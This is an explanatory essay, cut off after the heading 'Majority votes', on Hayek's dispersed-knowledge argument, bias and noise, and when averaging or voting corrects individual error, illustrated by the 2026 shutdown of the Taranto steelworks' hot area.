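# Whether institutions can correct individual bias: Hayek's knowledge problem and the case for decentralised judgement

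## The question: many biased judges or one good one

In a 1945 essay, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992) argued that the facts and aims relevant to social decisions are scattered among many people, and that no one person can know them all. This is called the knowledge problem. Other writers have added that markets, elections and legislatures may decide better than any of their members would alone, even though those members favour themselves and have prejudices. Both claims support decentralised judgement, in which many people and bodies each have a say or settle part of a question, over leaving the whole question to one judge.

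### A town and its steelworks

Both claims are about decisions such as whether a town should close a polluting factory. Taranto, in southern Italy, has faced that decision for more than a decade. Its steelworks, long called Ilva and now Acciaierie d'Italia, was once the largest in Europe. Eleven residents from a parents' association sued to stop the "hot area", where blast furnaces turn raw materials into steel. A Milan appeals court ruled in their favour in July 2026. Italy's highest court, the Court of Cassation, upheld the order on 29 October, although the government opposed it and had committed about €5 billion to the steelmaker, according to Reuters' *Italy's top court upholds shutdown of former Ilva steelworks* (2026). The company began the shutdown on 3 November, according to Sky TG24's *Ex Ilva Taranto, iniziato spegnimento altiforni dell'area a caldo* (2026).

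No single office holds all the facts needed to decide this well. The hot area is the dirtiest part of the works, with fumes, fine dust and asbestos in some sections of the furnaces, according to Il Post's *L'ex ILVA deve chiudere davvero* (2026). Residents and their doctors know things about the effects that a ministry does not. People farther away know what harm a closure would do. The group's northern plants, at Genoa, Novi Ligure and Racconigi, ran only on steel from Taranto. Nicola Appice, a union representative at Genoa, told Il Post that a promised 35,000 tonnes of steel coil a month would let his plant use a good part of its capacity. A judge in Milan could learn this from Appice, but would first have to know to ask him.

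The decision also needs forecasts, and for health the nearest evidence comes from closures elsewhere. *Health and economic benefits of energy, urban planning, and food interventions* reports that the local community had 6,744 fewer emergency visits for cardiovascular trouble in the three years after the Shenango coke works near Pittsburgh shut in January 2016. *The Oakville Oil Refinery Closure and Its Influence on Local Hospitalizations* records a fall of 2.2 respiratory hospital stays per 1,000 people a year, or roughly 350 stays, after a refinery closed in 2004–05 in Oakville, a Canadian town of 160,000. Nearby Toronto had no such fall. These results may not carry over to Taranto, where by October 2026 the last working furnace was only being kept warm. The estimated health gain from closing it therefore depends heavily on what one thinks the plant would otherwise have done.

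Losing a job can also shorten a life. Yu, Kezios and colleagues (2025), in *Layoff experience in adulthood and all-cause mortality among US adults, 1979-2022*, found about 19 more deaths per 10,000 person-years among Americans laid off once than among those never laid off. The steelmaker sought income support for 6,964 workers in Taranto, according to Radiocor's *Ex Ilva*. If all of them lost their jobs and the American figure applied, there would be about 13 extra deaths a year, with a margin of error from fewer than one to about 25. Part of the American difference may arise because sick people are more likely to lose their jobs. Song and Lim (2020), in *The Long-Term Effect of Job Loss on Mortality*, tried to avoid this problem by studying mass layoffs at Chinese state firms, which resulted from government policy rather than the workers' health. They still found a death rate 1.5 times as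 high among those laid off.

Even if all these forecasts were exact, they would not settle how much illness a job is worth, or whether a child's illness counts for more than an equal illness in an adult who chose to work at the furnace. These are contested value questions, meaning that informed and reasonable people disagree about them. According to Teleborsa's *Ex Ilva, Cassazione conferma stop* (2026), the Cassation judges held that the right to work cannot be set against health. The metalworkers' unions spoke instead of the dignity of thousands of workers and their families, and asked for public money to build a cleaner plant.

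### Ignorance, random error and bias

A judge, meaning anyone whose judgement bears on the decision, may not know enough. A minister who doesn't know that Genoa depends on Taranto's steel will not consider Genoa. More information solves this problem if somebody can get it to the minister.

Random error is as likely to fall on one side of the truth as on the other. A careful forecaster with little data may overestimate the number of hospital stays avoided for one factory and underestimate it for the next, with no pattern to the errors. Bias is error that consistently falls on the same side, measured against some standard of correct judgement. A consultant who depends on contracts from steelmakers and consistently underestimates the harm their plants cause is biased in this sense, but may be sincere.

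Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, illustrate the difference between bias and noise with teams firing at targets. One team's shots land close together but well away from the bull's-eye, which is bias. Another team's shots scatter all around it, which is noise. From the back of the targets, where the bull's-eye isn't visible, an onlooker can still see which team's shots scatter, but not whether a tight cluster is on the centre or off it. Similarly, if ten experts agree about Taranto, their agreement alone does not show whether they are all right or all wrong by the same amount.

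In *Bias in Judgment*, a review of research on individuals and groups, Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996) start from the premise that the concept of bias "assumes that one can specify a non-biased standard". That standard may come from logic or probability theory, or from convention, such as the legal rule that jurors must ignore a defendant's race.

We can check a weight against a better scale and a forecast against events, though checking a forecast takes more work. Three years after a closure, somebody can count the hospital stays and use a place like Toronto to estimate what would have happened without the closure. Weighing jobs against lung health has no comparable standard, or none that both sides accept, and philosophers dispute whether there is a right answer that could serve as one.

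The philosopher Thomas Kelly defines bias as systematic departure from a genuine norm. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, points out that when people hold different norms, each finds the other biased by a private standard, sees that their own conduct meets that standard, and concludes that they have no bias at all. A Taranto parent and a Taranto steelworker could accuse each other in this way for years. Their disagreement does not prove that either of them is biased. Kerr and colleagues note that when two sets of judges reliably differ, at least one must be wrong, but only on tasks that have a single unbiased answer. Estimating how many tonnes of steel Genoa needs is plausibly such a task, but judging how much a job is worth may not be.

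The word "bias" has two other uses that could cause confusion. Some philosophers, including Johnson, use it neutrally for any assumption that lets a mind choose between conclusions that fit the evidence equally well. Human vision, for instance, assumes that light comes from above. The argument about institutions is about correcting errors, so it needs a sense of "bias" that implies error. Everyday speech, on the other hand, often reserves the word for favouritism. In a critical review of Kelly's book, headed *Bias*, the reviewer imagines a basketball referee who always misapplies the same rule against the attacking player, whichever team has the ball. The reviewer calls this referee incompetent, not biased. Under the definition used here, the calls are biased because they consistently err in one direction. This definition is more useful for designing institutions, since a steady error does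 the same damage whether it comes from a bribe or a misread rulebook.

### Pooling, cancelling and restraining

Institutions can help with these failings in three ways. They can pool information, so that facts held by different people inform one decision. They can cancel errors by combining judgements whose mistakes point in opposite directions. They can restrain power by stopping somebody from acting on a bad judgement.

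Aggregation is any procedure that turns many judgements into one result, such as a price, a vote or an average. It is usually meant to pool information or cancel out individual biases. Elizabeth Anderson's *The epistemology of democracy* (2006), for example, favours a view of democracy as a way of pooling widely distributed information about public problems. An institutional check is a rule that restrains decision-makers by letting one person or body block, correct or replace another's decision.

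Writers on the merits of markets and democracy often run these jobs together. At Taranto they come apart.

The Court of Cassation restrained the company without pooling knowledge, since its judges collected no new facts about dust or jobs. They held that the lower court had adequate evidence of "serious and significant" dangers and had respected both precaution and proportionality (Pace, 2026, *Ex Ilva, la Cassazione conferma lo stop all'area a caldo*). The ruling bound the company whether or not the government had been right to want the furnaces kept running. Checks had earlier worked in the plant's favour. After magistrates seized the hot area in July 2012, a law passed that year let production continue on condition of a clean-up, and the Constitutional Court upheld it in April 2013. Checks can stop good decisions as well as bad ones, although their supporters tend to think of the bad ones.

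Taranto also tried to aggregate its residents' judgements, but few of them voted. In April 2013 it held an advisory referendum with two questions, one on closing the whole works and one on closing only the hot area. Of the 173,061 people entitled to vote, 33,774 (19.5%) took part, far below the required half, according to the Italian news site Blitz quotidiano. Closure won among those who voted. Turnout was lowest in Tamburi, the district beside the plant, where people presumably knew most about living next to it.

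Costa (2013), in *Some reflections on the city of Taranto referendum on ILVA*, suggests that residents may have stayed at home because they feared for their jobs more than for their health, and merely taking part seemed a threat to the status quo. This is a conjecture made after the event, and party and union calls to abstain may also explain some of the low turnout. But if Costa is right, the votes cast were a biased sample of the town's preferences, and careful counting could not have corrected that. Even a full turnout would have produced only two yes-or-no answers, neither about asbestos or steel coil, and the government would have been free to ignore both.

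An institution could also cancel errors and do nothing else. If ten epidemiologists read the same file and each forecasts the hospital stays avoided without consulting the others, averaging their forecasts will tend to offset errors in opposite directions, but any bias they all share will remain. The average adds no facts to the file, and nobody has to follow it. A public hearing does roughly the opposite. It might gather testimony from doctors from Tamburi, furnace crews and Appice from Genoa, then pass everything they said to one minister who has already made up his mind.

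If that minister's word were final, he would be a single judge, meaning one person, body or AI system whose judgement settles a question for everyone. Nobody in Taranto has held that position. The Court of Cassation came close on the hot area, since its ruling ended the case, but other people kept deciding the rest. By 10 November two steel companies, Arvedi and Jindal, had bid for the group, and talks at the labour ministry had extended the workers' income support to February 2027, according to Radiocor. A single judge of the whole matter would consider the dust, the coil, the bids and how to weigh work against health, and give one answer that bound everybody.

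### The argument in five premises

The case against giving anyone that role can be set out as follows.

1. The knowledge relevant to social decisions is scattered among many people.
2. Every judge is partial.
3. Some institutions use scattered knowledge and offset the partiality of the people in them.
4. No single judge can do as well as these institutions.
5. All of this holds for questions of value as well as for questions of fact.

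"Partial" in premise 2 must mean that each judge is biased, because if it meant that each judge sees only a part, premise 2 would repeat premise 1. Premise 3 is about only some institutions, so Taranto's failed referendum does not refute it. The premise is still demanding, because it requires the same institution, or set of institutions, to both gather knowledge and offset bias.

Premises 1 and 2 do not establish premise 3. Even if each person knows little and has some bias, it does not follow that people together know more and are less biased, because they may all share the same bias. Kerr and colleagues reviewed the experiments on whether groups or individuals are more biased and found no general pattern. They concluded that the answer depends on factors such as the size of the group, the kind of bias and, above all, how the group reaches its judgement.

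Premise 4 is the most ambitious of the five. It has to hold against the best single judge anyone can describe, including one who reads the transcript of the hearing, commissions the ten forecasts and has no stake in the steelworks. A defender must explain what such a judge would still lack. The problem of standards applies to Premise 5. The meaning of "offsetting partiality" is clear when someone can count hospital stays afterwards, but much less clear when people disagree about what those stays are worth. A person could consistently accept the first four premises for the tonnage of steel and reject the fifth.

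If all five premises hold, an AI system that settled contested value questions for everyone would decide them less well than suitable institutions staffed by biased people, because it too would be a single judge. This would be true however capable or well-meaning the system was, so improving it would be no reason to hand those questions over to it. The inference works only if premises 2 and 4 are true of artificial judges as well as human ones. The usual grounds for believing them are facts about people, such as limited attention, a salary from the steelworks or a cousin on the furnace crew. An AI system has no salary or relatives, but it may have picked up biases from the people who wrote its training data or paid for its development.

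## Hayek's argument from dispersed knowledge

Hayek developed his argument during a dispute about socialism called the calculation debate. It began in 1920, when another Austrian economist, Ludwig von Mises, published *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*. Mises asked how a state that owned every mine and factory would decide what to do with them. He accepted that its officials could know what they wanted. They could see that 1,000 hectolitres of wine are better than 800, and could decide whether they preferred the wine to 500 hectolitres of oil. But he argued that they could not work out which way of producing the wine used the fewest resources.

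Mises's example was a new railway. The line would make some goods cheaper to move, but building it would take labour, iron, coal and machines. To compare the saving with the cost, the planners would have to express both in one unit, and he thought only money prices could provide one. Iron has a price because people who own iron sell it to people who want it. When the state owns all the iron, nobody trades it, so no price forms and the planners cannot make the comparison.

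Mises admitted that calculating in money leaves some things out. A calculation of the profit from a waterworks cannot include the beauty of the waterfall it would spoil, and Mises said the same of health and honour. He thought this posed no great difficulty because people can value such things directly and then weigh them against the money, but the people of Taranto have found that harder than he supposed.

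The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in 1936 and 1937. Under his "market socialism", as an Econlib biography describes it, the government would own the major industries and a central planning board would set their prices. The board could announce a price for each good, raise it if the good ran short, lower it if stocks piled up, and continue until supply matched demand, so it would not need to calculate the right prices beforehand. Factory managers would treat the announced prices as fixed and plan around them. Abba Lerner, another economist sympathetic to socialism, defended a similar scheme. If they were right, a society could have the prices Mises asked for without private owners.

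### The steps of the 1945 essay

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) turned the debate towards what any planner could know. Hayek granted that if one mind had every fact about resources, techniques and people's preferences, finding the best use of the resources would be a matter of logic. But these facts exist as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" held by separate people, so a society needs a way to use knowledge that nobody possesses in full. Everyone who runs a business already plans, so Hayek saw the dispute as one about whether one authority should plan for the whole economy or many people should each plan their own part.

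Whether central planning or decentralised decision-making works better depends on the kind of knowledge that matters. Scientific knowledge consists of general rules, and a planner can hire people who know them. Hayek was more interested in knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which tramp steamers are about to sail half empty, and a foreman knows that a machine is standing idle. Most of an estate agent's knowledge is about opportunities that will soon be gone. Hayek thought that educated people looked down on this sort of knowledge, although putting an idle machine to work can be as useful as inventing a better one. Almost everyone has some knowledge of this kind that nobody else has, and other people benefit from it only if that person makes the decisions that depend on it or helps to make them.

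Hayek argues that a central authority could not get all the knowledge it needs by asking everyone for reports, because it can only handle reports as statistics, and to produce statistics its clerks must lump together things that differ in place and quality. A national total for steel coil counts a tonne in Taranto and a tonne in Genoa as the same, though only the tonne in Genoa can keep the Genoa plant running this week. A decision may depend on exactly the details that the total leaves out.

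Planners would also need to collect the facts quickly, because conditions change. If nothing changed, they could collect the facts once, however long it took, and then follow the plan. Hayek held that economic problems arise only because of change. He thought economists saw steady yearly totals in official statistics and wrongly concluded that little was changing underneath. In his view, the totals stay steady because people adjust every day, as when one supplier steps in after another fails to deliver.

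From all this, Hayek concluded that decisions must go to the "man on the spot". Almost any event in the world might affect what that person ought to do, and he cannot follow them all, but Hayek argues that he does not need to. He need not know why screws of one size have become scarce, only how much harder they are to get than the other things he might use. Prices give him that information in a single number.

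### A shortage of tin

Hayek gives the example of tin becoming scarcer, either because a new use for it has appeared somewhere in the world or because a source of supply has failed. He thought it "very significant" that users need not know which has happened. They find that tin costs more, and they use less of it.

Suppose tin costs $20 a kilo and the mines supply 100 tonnes a week. A solder maker buys 40 tonnes, a cannery 40 and a pewter workshop 20. The cannery and the workshop each have a more valuable and a less valuable use for the metal.

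| Use | Tonnes a week | Highest price worth paying, per kilo |
|---|---|---|
| Solder | 40 | $60 |
| Cans for acidic fruit | 30 | $45 |
| Pewter tankards | 10 | $35 |
| Cans for dry goods | 10 | $24 |
| Pewter souvenirs | 10 | $22 |

A mine floods and supply falls by 25 tonnes. Buyers who cannot get their usual delivery offer more. Once the price passes $22, the workshop stops making souvenirs, which frees 10 tonnes. Above $23, a scrap dealer finds it worthwhile to recover 5 tonnes from old solder. Above $24, the cannery packs its dry goods in something else, which frees another 10 tonnes. At $25 the firms want 80 tonnes and sellers have 80, so buyers stop bidding the price up.

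The firms have given up souvenirs worth $220,000 and dry-goods cans worth $240,000, and the recovered scrap cost $115,000 to produce, so the flood costs $575,000 a week. An official who knew only the size of the shortfall might cut every firm's delivery by a quarter. The solder maker would lose 10 tonnes worth $60 a kilo, or $600,000. The cannery and the workshop would lose another $350,000 between them, and nobody would call the scrap dealer. The same flood would then cost $950,000.

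An official who knew every figure in the table and the scrap dealer's costs could have matched the market. Hayek accepted that it was "just conceptually possible" for a single mind with all the information to do so. In the market, each person needed only the price and the facts of their own business. The effects of a real shortage would also spread further, to whatever the cannery now uses instead of tin, and then to the substitutes for that.

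Lange could have accepted all of this. His Central Planning Board would announce a price of $20 and receive orders for 100 tonnes against a supply of 75. It would then try $22.50, $23.50 and finally $25, at which orders would equal supply. The same firms would make the same savings. The example shows that prices are useful, but not that only private owners can produce them.

Hayek needed further reasons for preferring the market, and the essay gives two. First, a board must decide what counts as a single good. Tin differs in purity, port and date of delivery. Traders can agree on a different price for each combination, but a board would have to group them and lose detail, as happens in statistics. Second, Hayek wrote that costs do not stay low by themselves, and that an inefficient manager can easily waste the margin on which a firm's profit depends, even with the same equipment as his rivals.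 A board can order its managers to produce as cheaply as possible, but it cannot know how cheap that is unless competitors are free to enter the market and undercut them.

### Competition, learning and the limits of prediction

Hayek's 1968 lecture at Kiel, published in English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), is mainly about competition as a way of finding facts that would otherwise remain unknown or unused. He argued that competition makes sense only when people do not know the result, just as nobody would hold a race or an examination if they already knew who would win. People even find out which goods are scarce, and how valuable they are, by competing. The lecture covers some facts that come to light only because people compete, whereas the 1945 essay mostly concerns facts that somebody already knows.

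Hayek also argued in the lecture that much of what people know is an ability to notice certain conditions, which they could not "recite in detail or report to a government agency". This is tacit knowledge, know-how that a person uses but cannot fully put into words or data. An experienced furnace hand may hear that something is wrong with a blast before any instrument shows it, but be unable to explain what he heard.

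Hayek conceded that nobody can test his claim directly in the cases that matter. To measure how well competition discovers facts, an observer would have to know the facts already, and then the competition would be pointless. He said people can check only whether societies that use competition discover more than societies that do not, and he thought history clearly showed that they do. But those societies differ in many other ways, including their laws, schools and politics, so the comparison is weaker evidence than he believed.

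Decades earlier, in *Economics and knowledge*, Hayek (1937) had asked how people in a market come to be right about anything. Economists said that markets tend towards equilibrium, which he defined as a state in which people's plans fit together. For example, if brickmakers prepare for 1,000 new houses and buyers have saved for 600, somebody will be disappointed whatever happens. The claim that a market tends towards equilibrium therefore means that people's expectations become more accurate over time. Economists had usually assumed this by imagining a perfect market in which everyone knows everything relevant. Hayek wanted them to study the "division of knowledge" as seriously as the division of labour, and he admitted that they were "pretty much in the dark" about when and how people learn.

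Hayek also noticed that people are bound to learn only the facts they run into while carrying out their plans. A market can therefore reach equilibrium because some people never come across facts that would have changed their minds. If the pewter workshop has never heard of a cheaper alloy, it may go on buying tin for years, and the price of tin will not correct the mistake. Hayek said plainly that such an equilibrium need not be the best one available. Writers who cite him for the view that markets reach the right outcome tend to leave this out.

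By the time he received the Nobel Memorial Prize in economics, Hayek was more worried about governments that believed they could predict the economy. His prize lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (Hayek, 1974), compared an economy to a ball game between players of similar ability. An observer who knew the state of each player's attention, heart, lungs and muscles at every moment could probably predict the score. Without those facts, the observer can still work out which game they are playing and what kinds of move to expect. Hayek thought economists were in much the same position, able to predict the general pattern but rarely the particular event. He concluded that a government should act less like a craftsman shaping an object and more like a gardener providing the right conditions for growth.

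### Three versions of the knowledge problem

These essays support at least three accounts of what a central planner would lack. The differences matter because a faster computer would solve the problem described by only one of them.

#### Too much computation

One reading of Hayek's argument is that a planner has the facts but cannot work through them. Hayek and the British economist Lionel Robbins did argue in the 1930s that a planned economy would have far too many equations to solve in practice. More recently, the economist Daron Acemoglu called Hayek's argument a "computational" critique of planning and wondered whether Hayek would have accepted planning if computers had improved enough. In *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems*, the economist Lynne Kiesling quotes Acemoglu and replies that he misreads Hayek, whose point was that we have no access to other people's minds.

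Computation is only part of the problem, and that part is close to solved. Suppose an economy has a million goods, and linear equations describe how much of each good goes into making the others. The schoolbook method of eliminating one unknown at a time would need roughly 300 million billion multiplications. But most goods use few others directly. If the average is 100, a program that starts with a guess and corrects it in rounds needs 100 million multiplications a round. Fifty rounds take 5 billion, which an ordinary laptop can do in seconds. Equations that allowed for a choice between production techniques would be harder to solve, but the number of goods alone is no longer a serious obstacle.

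Lange made a similar reply in the 1960s, when he suggested solving the equations on a computer. Cockshott and Cottrell (1996) extend his reasoning in *Information and Economics* and argue that modern information technology makes an efficient and equitable planned economy possible. In *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning*, Cockshott calls the market a rather slow computer because prices change only as firms change how much they produce. This can take months or years, and by then demand and resources have changed as well, so the calculation never finishes.

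Hayek agreed in 1968 that a true equilibrium never exists, but he did not count this against markets, since in his view their function is to keep adjusting. As for computers, he accepted in 1974 that once someone had the data it "should be easy enough" to insert them into the equations, but he thought the difficulty was getting the data.

#### Knowledge that people cannot or will not pass on

Some knowledge fails to reach the centre because people cannot express it. Kiesling borrows the economist Don Lavoie's example of riding a bicycle, which most people can do without knowing the physics of balance. Most of the examples in the 1945 essay, however, are facts that people can easily state. A shipper could tell an official that a steamer is half empty, just as the union representative in Genoa told a reporter how much steel his plant needed. Such facts stay local because nobody at the centre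 knows whom to ask, and because they change from week to week. Better communications help with both problems, so this part of Hayek's case is weaker now than in 1945.

Cockshott (1996), in *Hayek and planning*, argues that planning requires less communication than a market. A thousand firms that each buy from 50 suppliers have 50,000 trading relationships, each with its own quotes, orders and invoices. If each firm instead sent one report to a planning office and received one plan back, there would be 2,000 messages. These would be much longer than an invoice, so counting messages overstates planning's advantage, but Cockshott claims that they would still contain substantially less information in total.

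Cockshott (1997), writing on an economists' mailing list, quotes a correspondent named Duncan who thought this missed the point. On Duncan's reading of Hayek, the market not only calculates but also forces people to reveal what they privately know about their technology and how much they value things. If the planning office asks the cannery how much tin it can spare, the manager may say none, since he loses nothing by saying so. When tin costs $25 a kilo and the money comes out of his own profits, he finds that he can do without 10 tonnes.

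Lange's board would also charge $25, so how the cannery responds depends on whether its manager suffers when it loses money. Leonid Hurwicz, who according to Kiesling had studied under Hayek at the London School of Economics, helped found mechanism design, the branch of economics that deals with this problem. Its practitioners look for rules that give people a reason to act truthfully on what they know. A market is one such set of rules, and there may be others.

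#### Knowledge that does not exist until people act

Kiesling believes that even sophisticated AI cannot solve what she calls the contextual knowledge problem, because some facts about what people would pay do not exist to be collected until those people face a choice. Her example is a can of grapefruit sparkling water. Most people could not say what they would pay for one, but they would find out at an airport where cans were $1.99 and there was a free drinking fountain nearby. They might find out something different after a five-mile walk on a hot day, with cans at $1.49.

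The argument is more convincing for new products and methods than for her sparkling water example. A shop with records of past sales can often predict what a thirsty customer will do, even if the customer cannot. New products and methods have no such records, which is a reason to let many people try different things. A government could also run many trials at once, so the argument is stronger against a single plan than against public ownership.

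### What a price leaves out

Hayek thought it a strength of prices that tin users need not know why tin is scarce, but the reason can matter a great deal to the public. Suppose no mine has flooded and a cartel of mine owners is holding back the 25 tonnes. It could sell the other 75 at $34 a kilo and take in $2.55 million a week, compared with $2 million before. The cannery and the workshop would save as much tin as they did after the flood, even though the mines could produce the missing 25 tonnes. Cockshott and Cottrell (2007), in *Against Hayek*, list information loss among the problems with treating prices as a communications system, and the cartel is a simple example.

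Samuel Bowles, Alan Kirman and Rajiv Sethi accept much more of Hayek. In *Friedrich Hayek and the Market Algorithm* (2017), they agree that markets use scattered knowledge, but deny that this proves the case for leaving markets unregulated. *Friedrich Hayek's Economy of Knowledge*, an introduction to the 1945 essay, describes a price as both a message about scarcity and a motive to respond to it. This distinction helps explain how both claims can be true. When a steelmaker pays for ore and coal but not for the illness its dust causes, the price of steel understates its full cost, and buyers in Genoa respond sensibly to a misleading price.

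Competition can make this worse. *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (Witt, 2013) reappraises Hayek's case for markets. The word "ambiguous" is fair, because a steelmaker looking for lower costs may discover a better furnace, or that it can save money by turning off its filters at night, when nobody inspects them.

In Hayek's defence, the blog post *The Understanding and Misunderstanding of Imperfect Information*, a response to a discussion of the 2017 article, argues that commentators miss important distinctions in his work. Hayek insisted on judging the market against methods that people could actually use, not against an ideal that nobody knows how to reach. A regulator who wants to correct the price of steel also needs knowledge, and may get it wrong.

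This is a good reason for care in regulating, but it does not rule regulation out. A government that charged steelmakers for each tonne of dust would need to estimate the harm per tonne, but it could leave the managers and furnace crews to work out how best to reduce the dust at each plant. Hayek's argument supports leaving that decision to them, but it does not show that the right charge is zero.

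### Experts and biased judges

Estimating the harm from dust is largely a scientific task, and Hayek conceded that for scientific knowledge "a body of suitably chosen experts may be in the best position". He added that somebody must still choose the experts, and that science is only a small part of what a society needs to know. But his argument gives a court no reason to prefer a thousand residents to five good epidemiologists for estimating how many hospital stays a closure would prevent. It gives a better reason to ask residents about their own daily lives, such as when they sleep with the windows shut.

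The argument also concerns ignorance far more than bias. Everyone in the tin example understands their own business correctly and lacks only knowledge of one another's. The market can work even if they are selfish, since the cannery saves tin for the solder maker without caring about solder. But selfishness is a motive, and a selfish person can still judge accurately. Hayek says much less about what happens when people consistently misjudge the facts in the same direction.

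Hayek's "Economics and Knowledge" (1937) distinguishes between plans that fit one another and plans that fit the facts. If brickmakers, plumbers and buyers all expect the same housing boom, their plans fit together even if no boom comes. Their agreement does not show whether they are right, just as the tight cluster of shots seen from behind the target does not show whether the shots hit the centre.

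Hayek expected disappointment to correct such mistakes. A brickmaker who overestimates demand is left with unsold bricks and makes fewer next year. This works only if the error harms the person who makes it, and soon enough for that person to recognise the cause. Both conditions often hold for brickmakers, but neither held for a resident of Taranto who voted in 2013 on a mistaken view of the dust. One vote among 33,774 was very unlikely to change the result, and the illness it might have prevented could take years to appear.

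## Averaging and voting: which errors cancel

In Hayek's account, people learn from losses that they were wrong. An average or a vote can correct mistakes even if nobody learns anything, as long as people err in opposite directions. The best-known example is a competition at a livestock show in Plymouth, which the English statistician Francis Galton wrote up in 1907.

### The weight of an ox

Visitors to a livestock show paid sixpence for a card on which to guess what a fat ox would weigh as dressed meat, and the closest guesses won prizes. Galton later borrowed the cards, threw out 13 that were defective or illegible, and ranked the other 787. In *Vox Populi*, Galton (1907) gave the middle guess, or median, as 1,207 lb and the true weight as 1,198 lb, an error of less than one per cent. He used the median because a majority of competitors would have rejected any other figure as too low or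 too high.

Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, checked Galton's worksheets and found small errors in his published figures for the median guess and the ox's weight. The median was 1,208 lb and the ox weighed 1,197 lb. The mean guess, which Galton published three weeks later after a reader asked about it, was also 1,197 lb.

Most competitors did far worse than the mean. A quarter of them guessed 1,162 lb or less, and another quarter guessed 1,236 lb or more. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely the guesses spread around their mean, was about 62 lb. With that spread, the mean of 787 independent guesses will usually fall within four or five pounds of the mean that an unlimited number of similar competitors would have produced. So these competitors had almost no shared bias about this ox. If forgetting to allow for the hide had raised every guess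 by 50 lb, the mean would have risen by 50 lb too, and collecting more guesses would not have removed the error.

Galton thought that the average competitor was probably as good a judge of the ox as the average voter is of most political issues. But he described conditions that elections seldom meet. The competitors' judgements were "unbiassed by passion and uninfluenced by oratory". The fee deterred practical jokers, and perhaps also people who knew they could not judge cattle, while the prize gave all entrants a reason to try. Some competitors were butchers and farmers who had seen many carcasses weighed, whereas voters rarely find out what the policy they rejected would have done.

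### The error of an average

A short formula shows which errors an average removes. Suppose that *n* judges estimate the same quantity. Each judge's error has two parts. One is the shared bias, *b*, which is the same for everybody. The other varies from judge to judge, averages out at zero, and has a standard deviation of *s*, called the spread. The correlation *r* measures how closely these varying parts go together. It is 0 if the judges are independent, so that one judge's error tells you nothing about another's, and 1 if they all make the same error every time. The expected squared error of the judges' average is then

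b² + s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n

Squaring treats overestimates and underestimates alike and gives large mistakes more weight. The first term contains no *n* because the average of a hundred copies of the same bias is that bias. The second term comes from adding up the varying parts. Each of the *n* judges contributes s², each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of judges contributes rs², and averaging divides the total by n².

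Suppose experts forecast how many hospital stays a factory closure would prevent, and their forecasts have a shared bias of 5 stays and a standard deviation of 10. A single expert's expected squared error is 5² + 10², or 125. The table shows how this error changes as more experts join.

| Number of experts | Error if independent (r = 0) | Error if correlated (r = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125 | 125 |
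| 10 | 35 | 53 |
| 100 | 26 | 46 |
| 1,000 | 25 | 45 |

Averaging the estimates of a hundred independent experts removes 99 per cent of the variance from random error but none of the bias they share. If the experts' random errors have a correlation of even 0.2, averaging reduces that variance only from 100 to about 21, and it barely falls further if the town consults more experts.

An unbiased judge with a spread of 4 has an expected squared error of 16, which is lower than that of any group in the table. Even without their shared bias, 100 correlated experts would have an error of about 21. But if the judge had a bias of just over 3 stays, her error would rise above the 26 of the hundred independent experts. The town would also have to know which judge she was. If it picked one of the experts at random instead, the expected error would be 125.

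*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces the correlation term to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey samples and to a 1986 paper by Clemen and Winkler, who showed that positively correlated forecasts carry less information than their number suggests. Dividing the number of judges, *n*, by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*, where *r* is the correlation between their errors, gives the number of independent judges who would have the same random error. For 100 experts with a correlation of 0.2, that number is about five. *Odds Law* (2026) applies the same formula to voting committees and finds that at a correlation of 0.1, the vote shares of a thousand members are no more stable than those of about ten independent voters.

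The term *b* covers only the bias that everyone shares. If a consultant always underestimates the harm from steelworks and a campaigner always overestimates it, the average of their forecasts may still be about right. Because their leanings differ, they count as part of the spread in the formula, and averaging can remove them. This is the best argument for premise 3, that some institutions offset the partiality of their members. Nobody has to become less biased, but the opposing leanings on the panel must roughly balance. If the steelmaker chooses nine of the ten forecasters, averaging will preserve the steelmaker's view.

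A single judge can also use averaging, by making the same estimate on two occasions. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) puts the share of a person's error that varies between occasions at 20 per cent or more for guesses made in immediate succession and 49 per cent or more for guesses three weeks apart. A judge who waits and thinks again can therefore reduce part of her error. The rest is personal bias, which she repeats every time, so only other people's judgements can offset it.

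### Why more varied guesses are not always better

Another equation often appears in arguments for diverse groups. The political scientist and economist Scott Page calls it the diversity prediction theorem. It applies to any set of guesses, independent or not:

crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − variance of the guesses

For example, suppose the true number of hospital stays is 100 and two people guess 90 and 120. Their average is 105, so the crowd's squared error is 25. Their individual squared errors are 100 and 400, with an average of 250. Each guess is 15 away from 105, so the variance of the guesses is 225. Subtracting that variance from the average individual squared error of 250 gives the crowd's squared error of 25.

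Since a variance is never negative, the crowd's squared error cannot exceed the average squared error of its members, but the crowd may still do worse than most of them. If the true value is 100, and four people guess 100 while a fifth guesses 150, the average is 110, and four of the five were closer. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) stresses that the theorem does not show that the crowd is better than most individuals.

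The equation does not prove that more diversity makes a crowd more accurate, though *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (2020) observes that some people read it that way. More variance would reduce the crowd's error if the average individual error stayed the same, but the two usually change together. If the two guesses become 80 and 140, the variance rises from 225 to 900, but the average individual error rises from 250 to 1,000, so the crowd's error rises from 25 to 100. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023), which is mostly about a different theorem on diversity, points out that a group can have high diversity only if its average individual error is at least as high.

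According to *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (2024), the equation is equivalent to the definition of a variance, so no experiment could contradict it. A town cannot use the equation alone to decide whether to add a campaigner to a panel of consultants, because that depends on how large her errors would be and whether they would be in the opposite direction from the consultants' errors.

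### Majority votes

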